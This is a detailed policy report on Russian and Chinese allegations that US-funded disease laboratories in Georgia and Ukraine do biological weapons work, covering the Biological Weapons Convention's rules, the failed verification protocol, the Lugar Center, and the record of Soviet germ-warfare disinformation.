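# Weapons accusations against foreign-funded defensive laboratories, and what they mean for AI safety institutes

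## What the biological weapons ban permits, and why the United States paid for laboratories abroad

Russia accuses the United States of doing biological weapons work in public-health laboratories that it has paid for in Georgia, Ukraine and other former Soviet republics. The United States and the host governments answer that the laboratories diagnose disease and keep dangerous germs secure. The accusations date from about 2008 and intensified after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) recounts that Russia took its case to the United Nations Security Council three times that spring, with a dossier that eventually ran to more than 300 pages. Russia then called a special meeting of the members of the treaty that bans biological weapons, and later lodged a formal complaint with the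 Council, which in November rejected its request for a commission of inquiry. In June 2026, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material about the laboratories. Her office presented it as evidence of longstanding American funding for more than 120 of them, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026), a fact-check for the Irish outlet The Journal, rejected her account of the Ukrainian laboratories.

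The dispute over these laboratories is about the purpose of their work, which also determines whether the biological weapons treaty permits it. Hardly anyone denies that the United States paid for the work or that some of the germs were dangerous.

### A ban that turns on purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, covers the steps that come before use. Article I, as quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page on the treaty, commits members "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in kinds and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same commitment covers weapons, equipment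 and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile ends.

Lawyers call the rule about justification the general purpose criterion. Under this rule, whether work with any agent is allowed depends on its purpose and the quantity involved. There is no list of forbidden germs.

A public-health laboratory in a region where wild rodents carry plague may grow *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes the disease, to check that a new diagnostic test reacts to it and not to its harmless relatives. A weapons maker could start from the same culture. An outsider can't tell the purpose from the culture alone, and has to look at how much the laboratory grows, what equipment it owns, who receives the results, and whether the amounts fit the number of patients and samples it says it tests.

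Because the drafters wrote a general criterion instead of a list of banned agents, the ban already covers a germ that somebody designs next year. The drawback is that a freezer inventory cannot show whether a laboratory is complying, since a competent diagnostic centre ought to hold dangerous strains.

The word "protective" matters as much as "peaceful", because it lets states prepare against attack. Defensive research, meaning work on dangerous agents to detect, prevent or treat disease or attack, is lawful, and Article I does not specify which ministry may pay for it. Pentagon funding is therefore not a breach in itself, though it is a fair reason to ask questions. Article I also does not list research among the activities it bans, so the line between studying a threat and developing one is unclear. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, targeted this ambiguity in September 2026. According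 to Sputnik's *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026), a Russian state news report in Chinese, he told a seminar on the treaty that several states conduct military biological activities abroad under the pretext of peaceful aims such as preventive cooperation. This allegation is about purpose, so a list of strains or a funding contract cannot by itself refute it.

Three other articles bear on the dispute. Article V requires members to consult one another, directly or in a wider meeting, about any problem with the treaty's aims or application. Article VI lets a member ask the Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, and requires the others to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Article X commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. Zanders notes that the United States reports its foreign laboratory projects to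 the other members under Article X. The United States therefore presents projects that Russia calls a violation of the treaty as a way of fulfilling it.

The BWC has no inspectorate to determine who is right. The ban on chemical weapons has an international organisation to implement it, while the BWC has an office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, which members agreed in 2022 to expand from three staff to four. The unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) describes its tasks as supporting meetings, helping members carry out the treaty and running the exchange of yearly reports among the 189 members.

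### Yearly reports, and the inspections that never came

Those reports are called confidence-building measures. Members agreed on them in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", expanded them in 1991 and last changed the forms, slightly, in 2011. By 15 April each year, each member is supposed to describe the previous year's activities: its high-containment laboratories and biological defence programme, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons or defence work, and plants that make vaccines. Review conferences have urged members to report, but no article of the treaty requires them to.

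A full return can be informative. Georgia's return for 2017 included the Lugar Center near Tbilisi, the laboratory Russia has accused most persistently. *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) reports that the entry gave the floor area at each containment level, the staff and contractors, the level and sources of funding, and the publication policy.

Participation used to be poor but has improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), from the analyst Richard Guthrie's long-running series of reports on treaty meetings, puts the number of returns at 106 in 2023, the first year above one hundred, and 113 in 2024. The Geneva office had received 108 returns for 2025 by 12 September. About six in ten members now report. As of August 2025, 35 members had never reported, down from 62 in 2020.

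The count makes the system look more useful than it is, though. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) records the head of the Geneva office saying that 65 per cent of that year's reports were restricted, so only other governments could open them. He also described a poll of about 60 national officials at a workshop in late 2024. Of these, 29 per cent said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30 per cent said they hardly did, and only 7 per cent looked regularly. The sample was not random, but the respondents were the officials responsible for the subject in their own countries. He reminded delegates that the measures are no substitute for verification and were not designed to assess compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, also question whether the reports are complete and accurate, and note that few people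 have analysed them. Because most of the reports are closed to the public and few officials read them regularly, they can do little to calm a suspicion once it has spread.

Russia has proposed that members use the forms to report military biomedical activities they conduct on the territory of other states, a category that closely fits the American programme. Its delegation was still pressing for this in August 2026.

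Through the second half of the 1990s, members of the BWC tried to strengthen it by negotiating a legally binding protocol in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. The protocol would have added compulsory declarations, visits to facilities and investigations by a standing organisation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defensive work and commercial secrets. The group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. CBW Events observes that without the consensus rule the work could have continued, as a number of delegates wanted.

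The refusal left the United States in an awkward position two decades later. Inspections probably would not have satisfied Russia, but the accused governments have no standing body of inspectors whose files they could cite, and Washington bears much of the responsibility for that.

The treaty's members returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text. They still disagree on harder questions, including whether any verification arrangement should be legally binding. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has separately objected to several passages. The group's last session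 runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, again under the consensus rule.

### From Soviet weapons sites to disease surveillance

The laboratories grew out of the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had built a huge biological weapons complex in breach of the treaty it had joined. In 1991 the complex's stores, test grounds and research institutes were scattered among fifteen new states, several of them nearly bankrupt, and the central command that had overseen them fell apart.

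The United States responded that year by starting the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. It dealt mostly with nuclear weapons at first but soon expanded to chemical and biological sites. Institutes across the region kept collections of dangerous strains, often in poor conditions, and the scientists who knew how to use them were losing their pay and standing. Guarding the sites could not solve these problems. Zanders describes a growing fear in the 1990s that such scientists would sell their knowledge to other countries. Paying them to do civilian research at home cost little by comparison.

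In 1994 Russia joined the United States, Japan and the European Union in founding the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which financed civilian projects for former weapons specialists. A sister organisation in Kyiv did the same for Ukraine, Georgia and some of their neighbours. Russia announced its withdrawal from the Moscow centre in 2010, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2014. Russia's participation weakens any claim that foreign funding for ex-Soviet biologists was sinister from the start, but it is not evidence about what later projects did.

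The Defense Department ran most of the American effort because the effort was about weapons. From the late 1990s, its Defense Threat Reduction Agency distributed the money. That is why a military agency's name appears on contracts with provincial health laboratories, and a reader who sees such a contract without knowing this history can easily draw a more sinister conclusion.

A programme for dismantling weapons ended up paying for disease surveillance partly because the tasks overlap. A country that wants to clear strains out of a dozen badly locked freezers needs one good laboratory to move them to and staff trained to handle them. The same laboratory and staff can then identify outbreaks, and a country that identifies outbreaks quickly is also better placed to notice a deliberate one. Alvira (2022) describes how the programme helped to turn Soviet weapons facilities into civilian ones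 for public-health research. The programme also had a model in the joint research and training stations that US Army and Navy medical units had run in Africa, South America and South East Asia, some since the Second World War. These stations had built up local expertise against infectious disease and a good deal of trust between scientists.

The programme's critics can reasonably reply that this drift made it harder to explain, because surveillance, unlike securing a weapons site, has no obvious end point and keeps American defence money going to laboratories near Russia's borders year after year.

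### The Lugar Center and the Ukrainian laboratories

The best-known product of the programme is the Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research outside Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia. It is named after a US senator who was among the programme's main sponsors. Georgia established it in 2011 under another name, and it began operating in 2013 as part of the national disease control agency.

Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, toured the centre with a group of foreign experts in 2018 and described it as a civilian facility, the first in the region with a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the standard for work on serious or lethal human diseases. It diagnoses outbreaks, supports Georgia's public-health programmes, surveys animals and insects for infection, and holds the national collection of bacteria and viruses. A unit of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, a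 US military medical institute, is a tenant, and nine American military personnel worked in the building at the time.

The centre reported that its staff tested some 3,400 samples for especially dangerous pathogens in 2017. Nearly all were soil, rodents, or parasites such as ticks and fleas, and 145 came from patients. Eighteen yielded a confirmed culture. The centre's projects included a study of plague strains in rodents along the border with Azerbaijan and another on coronaviruses in bats. In 2013 researchers had identified the Akhmeta virus, a previously unknown relative of smallpox, which they named after the district where it was found. The centre was built with more high-containment space than it used. Some of that space had failed certification, and staff used the spare rooms for less hazardous work.

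Every item on that list has an ordinary explanation in a country with natural plague, though an accuser could make any of them sound alarming. Judging them under the general purpose criterion requires looking at quantities, records and equipment.

Ukraine had no comparable flagship laboratory. Its cooperation with the United States rests on an agreement that the US Defense Department and the Ukrainian health ministry signed on 29 August 2005. According to its title, the agreement aims to prevent the spread of technology, pathogens and expertise that could be used to develop biological weapons. Under it, the United States funded laboratories across the country, including Soviet-era institutes. The European Union was also a donor. Through the science centre in Kyiv, it supported an anti-plague station in Simferopol before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. For years, the websites of the US embassy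 and the science centre listed details of many projects, including their budgets and contractors. Hostile articles appeared early. One in October 2013 denounced a planned level 3 laboratory near Merefa, outside Kharkiv, as part of an American network for collecting other nations' germs.

Zanders calls the Russian charges information warfare. They also fit the broader idea of political warfare, the use of means short of war, including propaganda and diplomacy, to weaken an opponent. An accusation can serve that purpose and still be true. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons whose research Alvira summarises, holds that one Russian aim is to end American support for the laboratories in neighbouring states, and the American presence in them. Zanders regards the precise motives as uncertain, but suggests that they may have to do with Vladimir Putin's ambition to regain control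 over former Soviet territory at a time when Georgia and Ukraine were moving closer to the European Union and NATO.

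## The case made by Russia and China

Russian officials make two claims about the laboratories. The more serious is that the United States and its partners developed components of biological weapons close to Russia's borders. The more modest is that there are reasonable questions about the laboratories, which Washington and the host governments have a duty to answer, if necessary before an international inquiry. Officials often switch between the two claims within a few sentences. Nearly all of Russia's support abroad, including China's, is for the more modest claim.

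### The campaign from 2018 to 2026

Complaints about American-funded laboratories began about ten years before the present campaign took shape. On 11 September 2018 Igor Giorgadze, an exiled former Georgian minister of state security, told a news conference in Moscow that friends in Georgia had given him documents about the Lugar Center. He said the centre could produce particularly dangerous bacteria and viruses, according to an Interfax report reproduced in translation by SSPC (2023), an Indian research society. He called for international verification and asked President Trump to look into the legality of the experiments. Myth Detector, a Georgian fact-checking site, quotes him as saying it was "quite possible" that US Army biologists and Pentagon contractors had run secret and often fatal experiments on Georgians. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, then asked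 the US State Department to explain.

On 4 October Major General Igor Kirillov, head of the Russian troops that defend against radiological, chemical and biological weapons, used Giorgadze's files to make an official accusation. *Russia claims US running secret biological weapons lab in Georgia* (2018), an Associated Press story in the Times of Israel, reports his claims that the United States paid for the whole centre, that its Georgian ownership was a cover, and that 73 volunteers had died in tests of a new drug there in 2015 and 2016. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes him as saying that 24 of them died in December 2015 alone and another 49 died as the trials went on. He inferred that the centre had really been studying a highly lethal agent. The Associated Press could not confirm the deaths, and the Pentagon rejected the whole account.

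Kirillov also suggested that the centre might be connected to African swine fever, which had cost Russian farmers heavily, and to the spread of ticks carrying Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in southern Russia. He said Giorgadze's papers included an American patent for a drone that releases infected insects. He described the centre as part of a network of American laboratories deliberately located near Russia and China, and called it "highly likely" that Washington was building up its military biological potential under cover of defensive research. Russian delegates at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) raised similar suspicions that month on behalf of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, the two breakaway regions of Georgia.

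By 2021 the complaint had grown to cover a worldwide network of laboratories, and China had joined Russia in making it. That November Russia told the other BWC members that the growth of foreign military biological work in countries near its borders was "a particular risk factor" (Russian Federation, 2021).

The invasion of Ukraine gave Russia a new source of evidence and a new reason to press the charge. On 10 March 2022, according to *Ukraine Briefing* (2022) by the independent organisation Security Council Report, the Russian defence ministry accused the United States of backing research in Ukraine and Georgia to create agents that would attack particular ethnic groups. Lavrov said the same day that the American laboratories in Ukraine violated the BWC and that their experiments "were absolutely not peaceful". Eight days later Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security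 Council that the defence ministry was studying materials from Ukrainian laboratories. He concluded that somebody had been creating components for biological weapons on Ukrainian territory, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8999th meeting* (2022). In May, in *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at UN Security Council briefing* (2022), he spoke a little more cautiously of projects with the "characteristic features of a secret military biological program".

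Russia then used the treaty's own procedures, as Lentzos describes in *Biological weapon allegations*, her account of that year for the Stockholm institute SIPRI. On 13 June Russia sent Washington its questions in a diplomatic note. It found the reply of 23 June insubstantial and on 29 June asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V. At that meeting, in September, it pressed four points: an American patent that it thought had uses in biological warfare, the collections of germs in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone that could carry spraying equipment, and the Pentagon's funding. On 24 October it lodged its complaint under Article VI. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia argued that the United States and Ukraine had still not given the "necessary explanations".

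The Council declined to open an inquiry, but Russia kept making the charge. In 2023 it sent the other members of the BWC the final report of a Russian parliamentary commission on how American specialists had set up laboratories in Ukraine. In *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov* (2024), Vorontsov, a deputy director of the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department who now usually presents the charge, cited that report as the detailed account of the alleged breach. Kirillov's slides of December 2023, *U.S. Military Biological Activities*, widened the charge again by setting the Ukrainian projects beside American research on coronaviruses and naming Anthony Fauci, long the most prominent US official on infectious disease, among the "persons involved".

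In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that the Ukrainian projects pointed to work on weapons components, and that American statements about USAID, the US aid agency, confirmed this. The English translation of his speech puts the work in the past tense, but TASS's *Ukraine may still be developing components for biological weapons* quotes him as saying that it "was, or still is" going on. He again left open whether the work was continuing when he spoke to the same committee on 20 October 2026, and he cited Gabbard's June release as confirmation, according to Sputnik's sister agency RIA Novosti. Two days later Sputnik reported his claim that the United States had itself labelled a laboratory in Odesa a biological weapons store.

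Russia has also accused more countries. In May 2026 Gennady Gatilov, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, accused Germany of running its own military biological programme in Ukraine. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, a 2026 analysis for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, is the most carefully reasoned version of the Russian case. It includes the accusation against Germany among several recent developments.

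### From the funding to the demand for an inquiry

Russia's argument starts with who funded the laboratories. The US Defense Department paid for them, and its 2005 agreement with the Ukrainian health ministry covered joint work on dangerous pathogens. In March 2022 Nebenzia argued that the real beneficiary was the Ukrainian military. He cited a $32 million assistance plan for laboratories in Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv and Kharkiv, which he said belonged to Ukraine's defence ministry. On his reading, the plan let the Pentagon set the tasks and choose the equipment, and required Ukraine to give American staff access. Armies usually spend their money on military needs, so on this view a defence ministry should have to explain why it finances a diagnostic laboratory in another country.

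Russia also objected to the laboratories' location. Kirillov treated it as a sign of hostile intent, and Nebenzia said that Washington used Ukraine for research too risky to do at home and that an accident could spill over borders at any time. The safety objection doesn't depend on the weapons charge. A Russian who accepted every American assurance about purpose could still object to a high-containment laboratory near the border, run with foreign money under rules that Russia has no say in.

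Russia cites the choice of germs as evidence that military interest, not the needs of Ukrainian patients, decided what the laboratories studied. The Ukrainian projects dealt with Crimean-Congo fever, hantaviruses and leptospirosis, among other diseases. Nebenzia pointed out that these occur naturally in both Ukraine and Russia, and argued that an attacker could therefore pass off a deliberate release as a natural outbreak. But in September 2022 Russia argued that the germs in Ukrainian collections had little to do with the diseases common in the country. Both arguments can be true only if they concern different strains.

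Whether any of this is a breach depends on how the treaty is interpreted. RIAC accepts the general purpose criterion and agrees that it leaves room for dispute about where defence ends. Under what it calls the Russian interpretation, research violates the treaty if, taken together, it creates an offensive capability, even if the researchers describe it as defensive or diagnostic. On that reading, Russia doesn't need to find a bomb or an order to build one. A programme that collects strains near Russia's borders and learns which animals carry them could be enough, if an attacker could use the combined knowledge.

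Secrecy makes the suspicion worse. Nebenzia said that since 2016 the United States and Ukraine had deliberately left several joint projects out of their yearly declarations. The separate American reports on cooperation under Article X do not answer this complaint, which is about the declarations. Vorontsov repeated in 2024 that the American declarations still omitted programmes abroad and their cost. Russia also says that strains and blood samples left Ukraine for foreign laboratories without a clearly stated purpose. RIAC reports that only 100 members made declarations in 2026 and only a third of these were public. The United States filed both a public and a restricted version. Germany filed nothing for the first time in forty years, which RIAC treats as support for Gatilov's accusation.

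Outsiders have no inspectors they can send to settle the matter. In March 2022 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Western governments quoted only the first part. Nebenzia reasonably replied that the UN learns about laboratories from what members declare, and that the accused had left these projects out. If he is right about the omissions, the UN's lack of knowledge is weak evidence that no programme existed. He also blamed Washington for resisting a verification protocol for nearly twenty years. Kirillov argued in 2024 that this resistance made it impossible to check American laboratories at home or abroad.

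Russia says it was entitled to go to the Security Council under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention because its questions under Article V had not been properly answered. Before the vote on 2 November 2022, recorded in the UN Security Council's *9180th meeting* (2022), the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyanskiy said that Western members had prejudged the outcome of an inquiry by deciding on their own authority that the evidence was unconvincing. He also complained that accusations against Russia were accepted as truth at once, while Russian documents were dismissed as propaganda. The proposed commission would have included every member of the Council. If the purpose of an inquiry is to find out whether a charge is true, proof should not be required before one is opened.

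### Where the two sides agree

Much of this is undisputed. The Pentagon funded the laboratories, which are in countries bordering Russia and held dangerous pathogens. Many yearly declarations are closed to the public, the BWC has no inspectors, and the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. Some of Russia's favourite quotations come from American officials. Kirillov's slides quote Victoria Nuland, then a US under secretary of state, saying that Ukraine had "biological research facilities" and that she feared Russian troops might seize materials from them. The right to complain under Article VI is also undisputed. Ireland and Mexico accepted that the Council could take up such a complaint, although neither supported Russia's draft.

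The two sides disagree about the purpose of the work, who controlled it, and whether Russia's questions have been answered. The Pentagon says Georgia's own disease control agency owns and runs the Lugar Center. The US ambassador told the Council that her government and Ukraine had gone through the allegations point by point at the September meeting.

The smaller claim could succeed even if those matters stayed unsettled, because it requires only that the undisputed facts be enough to oblige the accused to accept an inquiry. Under Article VI, a complaint should include all possible evidence confirming its validity, but the article does not specify how strong that evidence must be. Russia treats its documents as sufficient to start an investigation, while the governments that refused one wanted a credible case first.

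Lentzos reviewed the statements from the September 2022 meeting and found that only Russia alleged an actual violation. Eight other states (Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe) backed Russia's right to use the procedure and thought that the United States and Ukraine had questions to answer. All of the eight except Iran issued a joint statement saying that the questions remained unresolved.

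### Why China supports an inquiry

China went further than most of the eight, though it also stopped short of alleging a breach. It had been moving towards Russia's position for some time. In October 2021, the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers said that the United States had more than 200 biological laboratories abroad, that these were opaque, and that they threatened both countries' security (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers*, 2021). Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping repeated the complaint in Beijing on 4 February 2022, twenty days before the invasion, in a statement quoted in TASS's *US bioweapons activity poses threat to Russia, China*. The ministers had written of "military biological activities", but the presidents wrote of "bioweapons activities", which comes close to an accusation. The presidents still claimed only that these activities raised "serious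 concerns and questions" about compliance.

At the Council's first meeting on the subject, on 11 March, China's delegate said that any concern about biological weapons deserved the Council's attention and that Russia's needed comprehensive clarification and verification, according to the summary on UN Web TV. China also demanded data on the laboratories under American control around the world, which it said numbered 360, three times the figure in Gabbard's later release. At the September meeting, it added a list of questions to its statement. It also led support for further steps, including a complaint to the Council. Lentzos describes China's method as implication rather than assertion.

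China gave its fullest reasons on 2 November, when it was the only Council member to vote with Russia. Its deputy ambassador, Geng Shuang, argued from procedure. He said the treaty's members had held a consultative meeting, as the treaty provides, but the answers given there were incomplete, so Russia was entitled to go to the Council and its request was "reasonable and legitimate and should not be blocked". He said a fair and transparent investigation would resolve the doubts and uphold the treaty's authority. He did not say that he expected it to find a weapons programme. These arguments appeal to China partly because a government can accept them all and still believe the laboratories are innocent. They let China side with Russia against Washington without vouching for Kirillov's evidence.

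Geng also asked for early talks on a verification protocol, which he said had been stalled for more than twenty years. China has made this demand more consistently than the allegation. In the October 2025 debate where Vorontsov repeated the charge against Ukraine, Shen (2025) did not mention the Ukrainian laboratories. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian*, he called a verification mechanism "the most effective means for ensuring compliance" and welcomed concrete proposals from all sides.

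### What Russia wants to change in the treaty

Most of Russia's proposals for the BWC would close a gap that its accusation relies on. The main one is a legally binding protocol that covers every article of the treaty and provides for verification. In his slides, Kirillov says the protocol should list pathogens, toxins and specialised equipment. Lists would give inspectors something definite to look for, unlike a rule about purpose. In reply to those who say that biological work can't be verified, Vorontsov cites the expert groups of the 1990s, which found that verification measures could help build confidence that members were complying.

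Russia wants fuller yearly declarations until there is a protocol. As worded in Kirillov's slides, its proposal on work abroad would cover all biomedical research in the security field, including work for special services, and not just military projects. Members would also have to declare plants that make animal vaccines.

Russia also proposes a procedure for investigating complaints under Article VI. RIAC concedes that even a successful vote in 2022 would have led to difficulties, because the treaty does not say what kind of investigation should follow or how to conduct one. Two older proposals are still under discussion. One is a scientific advisory committee that would follow advances in biology, with equal rights of participation for all regions. The other is a set of mobile biomedical units that would help a country after a biological attack, investigate what had happened, and fight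 ordinary epidemics. RIAC's own suggestions include international talks on DNA synthesis services and a minimum set of facts that every member must declare.

Another target is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which lets the Secretary-General send experts to investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons. Its basic rules date from 1989, and the General Assembly approved them in 1990. Lavrov wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 to ask for a review. Russia and 16 other states supported strengthening the mechanism in their *Joint Statement* (2025). Algeria had joined them by the following October, when the group called for a review of the 1989 rules, according to Sputnik International's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). China signed both times. It had also agreed with Russia in 2021 that no other mechanism should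 duplicate the functions of the BWC, including the Security Council's role in it.

Russia insists that members adopt any of these changes only by consensus. It also rejects voluntary arrangements as a substitute for inspection, and in its 2021 statement it objected to offering "voluntary peer reviews" of laboratories in place of verification. By that standard, a transparency visit such as the one Lentzos made to the Lugar Center in 2018 cannot answer the accusation, however much the hosts show.

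## The case made by the accused governments: public health work and a long record of false charges

Georgia, Ukraine and the United States answer that the laboratories find and identify disease, that the host governments own and run them, and that the Biological Weapons Convention encourages its members to help one another with such work. They also point to Moscow's record. It has accused the United States of biological warfare on and off since 1949, and its own files show that it knew at least some of the accusations were false.

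### Disease surveillance, mostly in public view

Hanna Shelest, a Ukrainian analyst, and John Parachini of the American research organisation RAND set out the defence in UA: Ukraine Analytica's *Disinformation* (2023). They point out that the Pentagon's 2005 agreement with the Ukrainian health ministry, which covered institutes in Lviv, Odesa and Kyiv, rules out American ownership of the laboratories. They also point out that Ukraine regularly filed its yearly declarations.

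Georgia made a similar case in a memo to the other treaty members on 27 September 2018. The memo, summarised by Lentzos (2018) in *The Russian disinformation attack that poses a biological danger*, described the Lugar Center as an open civilian institution and invited foreign experts to visit that November. When Kirillov extended the charge to other neighbours a week later, Azerbaijan's defence ministry replied that no other state controlled a laboratory on its territory. An Uzbek defence ministry official said "We have never heard about it", according to Aliyev (2018), in *Russia Claims Threat of US ‘Biological Weapons Program’*.

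Much of the work was also public. Zanders notes that in July 2004, a year before the agreement, Ukraine gave a treaty meeting four papers on how it tracked and responded to outbreaks. The US Congress discussed project funding in open hearings, and the scientists published their findings. In 2022 Russia presented papers from captured Ukrainian laboratories as classified, although many had been on public websites for years. A government hiding a weapons programme would be unlikely to name its contractors on an embassy website. It could still hide a secret project among public ones, so the publicity makes the charge less likely to be true but doesn't rule it out.

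Russia also received the same kind of help for years. In *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021*, a chronology of Russian charges, Leitenberg estimates that the United States had spent about $2.2 billion by 2015 on converting former Soviet biological weapons sites, including sites in Russia. It spent about $1.8 billion more on destroying Russia's chemical weapons. Shelest and Parachini point out that an American report to Congress for 2007 described work on safety and security at former weapons laboratories in Russia. Russian officials therefore knew from experience how the programme operated.

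In March 2022 more than 800 Russian biologists signed a letter by their colleague Eugene Lewitin, which called the claims about Ukraine "absolutely groundless" and asked journalists to stop repeating them. The signatories had little to gain by contradicting their defence ministry in wartime. The Intercept (2022) reported that one of the projects Kirillov had presented as research on bats as weapons was a proposal for routine disease surveillance. Ukrainian laboratories destroyed cultures after the invasion, which Russia treated as a cover-up, but the World Health Organization had advised them to do so in case an attack released the germs.

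### The Soviet charges and how they came apart

Leitenberg (2019), in *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era*, counts about 20 Soviet allegations between 1949 and 1988 that the United States had used biological weapons, and groups them into ten campaigns. He also counts 18 allegations from Cuba, which later made a formal complaint, in 1997. He knows of no other country that has done anything similar.

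In the largest of these campaigns, from 1951 to 1953, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea publicly accused the United States of waging germ warfare in Korea. According to Aliyev (2018), in *Russia's "Biological" Information Operation Against the US and Georgia*, the story involved infected rodents and insects, and the Soviet side set up a commission of scientists that endorsed it.

The evidence against the story came out in 1998, when researchers obtained Soviet documents from 1953. On 2 May of that year, about two months after Stalin's death, the Presidium of the Soviet Council of Ministers approved a message telling Mao Zedong that reports of American germ warfare had rested on false information and that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious". Moscow stopped making the charge, but China and North Korea still make it. In 2015 the Chinese government closed a journal that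 had published a deathbed memoir on the subject by the Chinese army's wartime surgeon general.

The message is strong evidence that the charge was false, because the Soviet leaders were writing to an ally who had helped spread it. It is weaker evidence about who invented the story, because the leaders also claimed that someone had misled them, which was convenient so soon after Stalin's death.

The AIDS campaign is better documented. On 7 September 1985 the KGB told its Bulgarian counterpart in a telegram, *Information Nr. 2955*, that it was carrying out "active measures", the Soviet term for covert influence operations, in connection with the new disease. Its goal was "to create a favorable opinion for us abroad" by convincing people that AIDS had come out of secret American experiments with a new type of biological weapon. The researcher Christopher Nehring later found the telegram in the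 Bulgarian archives, according to the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*. The campaign probably began as early as 1983, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*.

Allied services adapted the story for their own purposes. *Active measure AIDS*, on the Czech history site minulost.cz, reports that in 1985 Czechoslovak intelligence planned to persuade Greeks that American military bases were the main source of AIDS infection. In October 1986 *Pravda*, the Communist Party's daily paper, printed a cartoon whose caption said the virus was created in Pentagon laboratories, citing "the opinion of some Western researchers". The cartoon is on the cover of the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), one of the reports in which Washington tried to expose the campaign while it was still running. The usual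 version said the virus came from Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland. Soviet outlets dropped the story in 1987 and 1988, and in 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, then head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, admitted that the KGB was responsible for it.

Two less famous cases resemble the present dispute more closely, because they concerned foreign-funded medical research. Leitenberg describes Soviet campaigns against a malaria research unit in New Delhi, which the World Health Organization ran with American money, and against a medical research centre in Lahore. The first campaign lasted from 1972 to 1975 and the second from the early 1970s to 1988. India and Pakistan each closed the site in their own country.

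Papers from Communist archives and a Russian official's confession discredited the Korean and AIDS stories. No inspection settled either one, and in the Korean case the proof took 45 years to appear. The evidence about the present campaign is weaker, consisting of public statements, their timing and the interests they serve.

### Leitenberg's chronology

After 1988 the Soviet charges stopped for several years. Some of the people who revived them had worked on the Soviet Union's own weapons. Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneev had headed the defence ministry directorate responsible for the Soviet biological programme until 1992. In March 1998, six years after Primakov's admission, he told a newspaper that a military laboratory abroad had created AIDS. He later suggested that foreigners had sent the Colorado beetles that were damaging Russian potatoes, a story that East German and Polish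 propagandists had used in the 1950s.

During the first SARS epidemic in 2003, a member of the Russian Academy of Medicine said the virus was a laboratory combination of measles and mumps. Leitenberg replies that neither virus is genetically related to SARS. He doesn't attribute every such story to the state, and thinks this scientist, two other public figures who talked about SARS, and a Communist leader who blamed the United States for bird flu in 2006 were probably speaking for themselves.

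Russian officials disagreed in 2007 about whether other countries were developing biological weapons. In May Nikolai Patrushev, head of the FSB, the main domestic security service, reportedly gave Putin a document alleging that Western medical centres were developing genetically engineered weapons against Russians. It apparently named the Harvard School of Public Health among them. In November the general who commanded the troops Kirillov later led said there was no official evidence that any country was developing biological weapons.

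Leitenberg traces the charges against Georgia's new laboratory to a *Pravda* article of 3 December 2009. He counts nine false allegations in that article and says hundreds more followed. In April 2012 Gennady Onishchenko, Russia's chief sanitary inspector, accused Georgia of introducing African swine fever into southern Russia as "economic subversion". Kirillov revived the swine fever allegation in 2018. In July 2013 Onishchenko called the Lugar Center a US Navy laboratory. The centre's director, Amiran Gamkrelidze, called the claim absurd and invited any specialist to check. Leitenberg adds that Gamkrelidze also invited Onishchenko directly and never heard back.

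The chronology is good evidence that Russian officials repeat charges after others have refuted them, but weaker evidence that one office directs the charges. Leitenberg attributes the whole campaign against the Georgian laboratory to the security services. That is plausible given the KGB's history, but a list of public statements cannot prove it.

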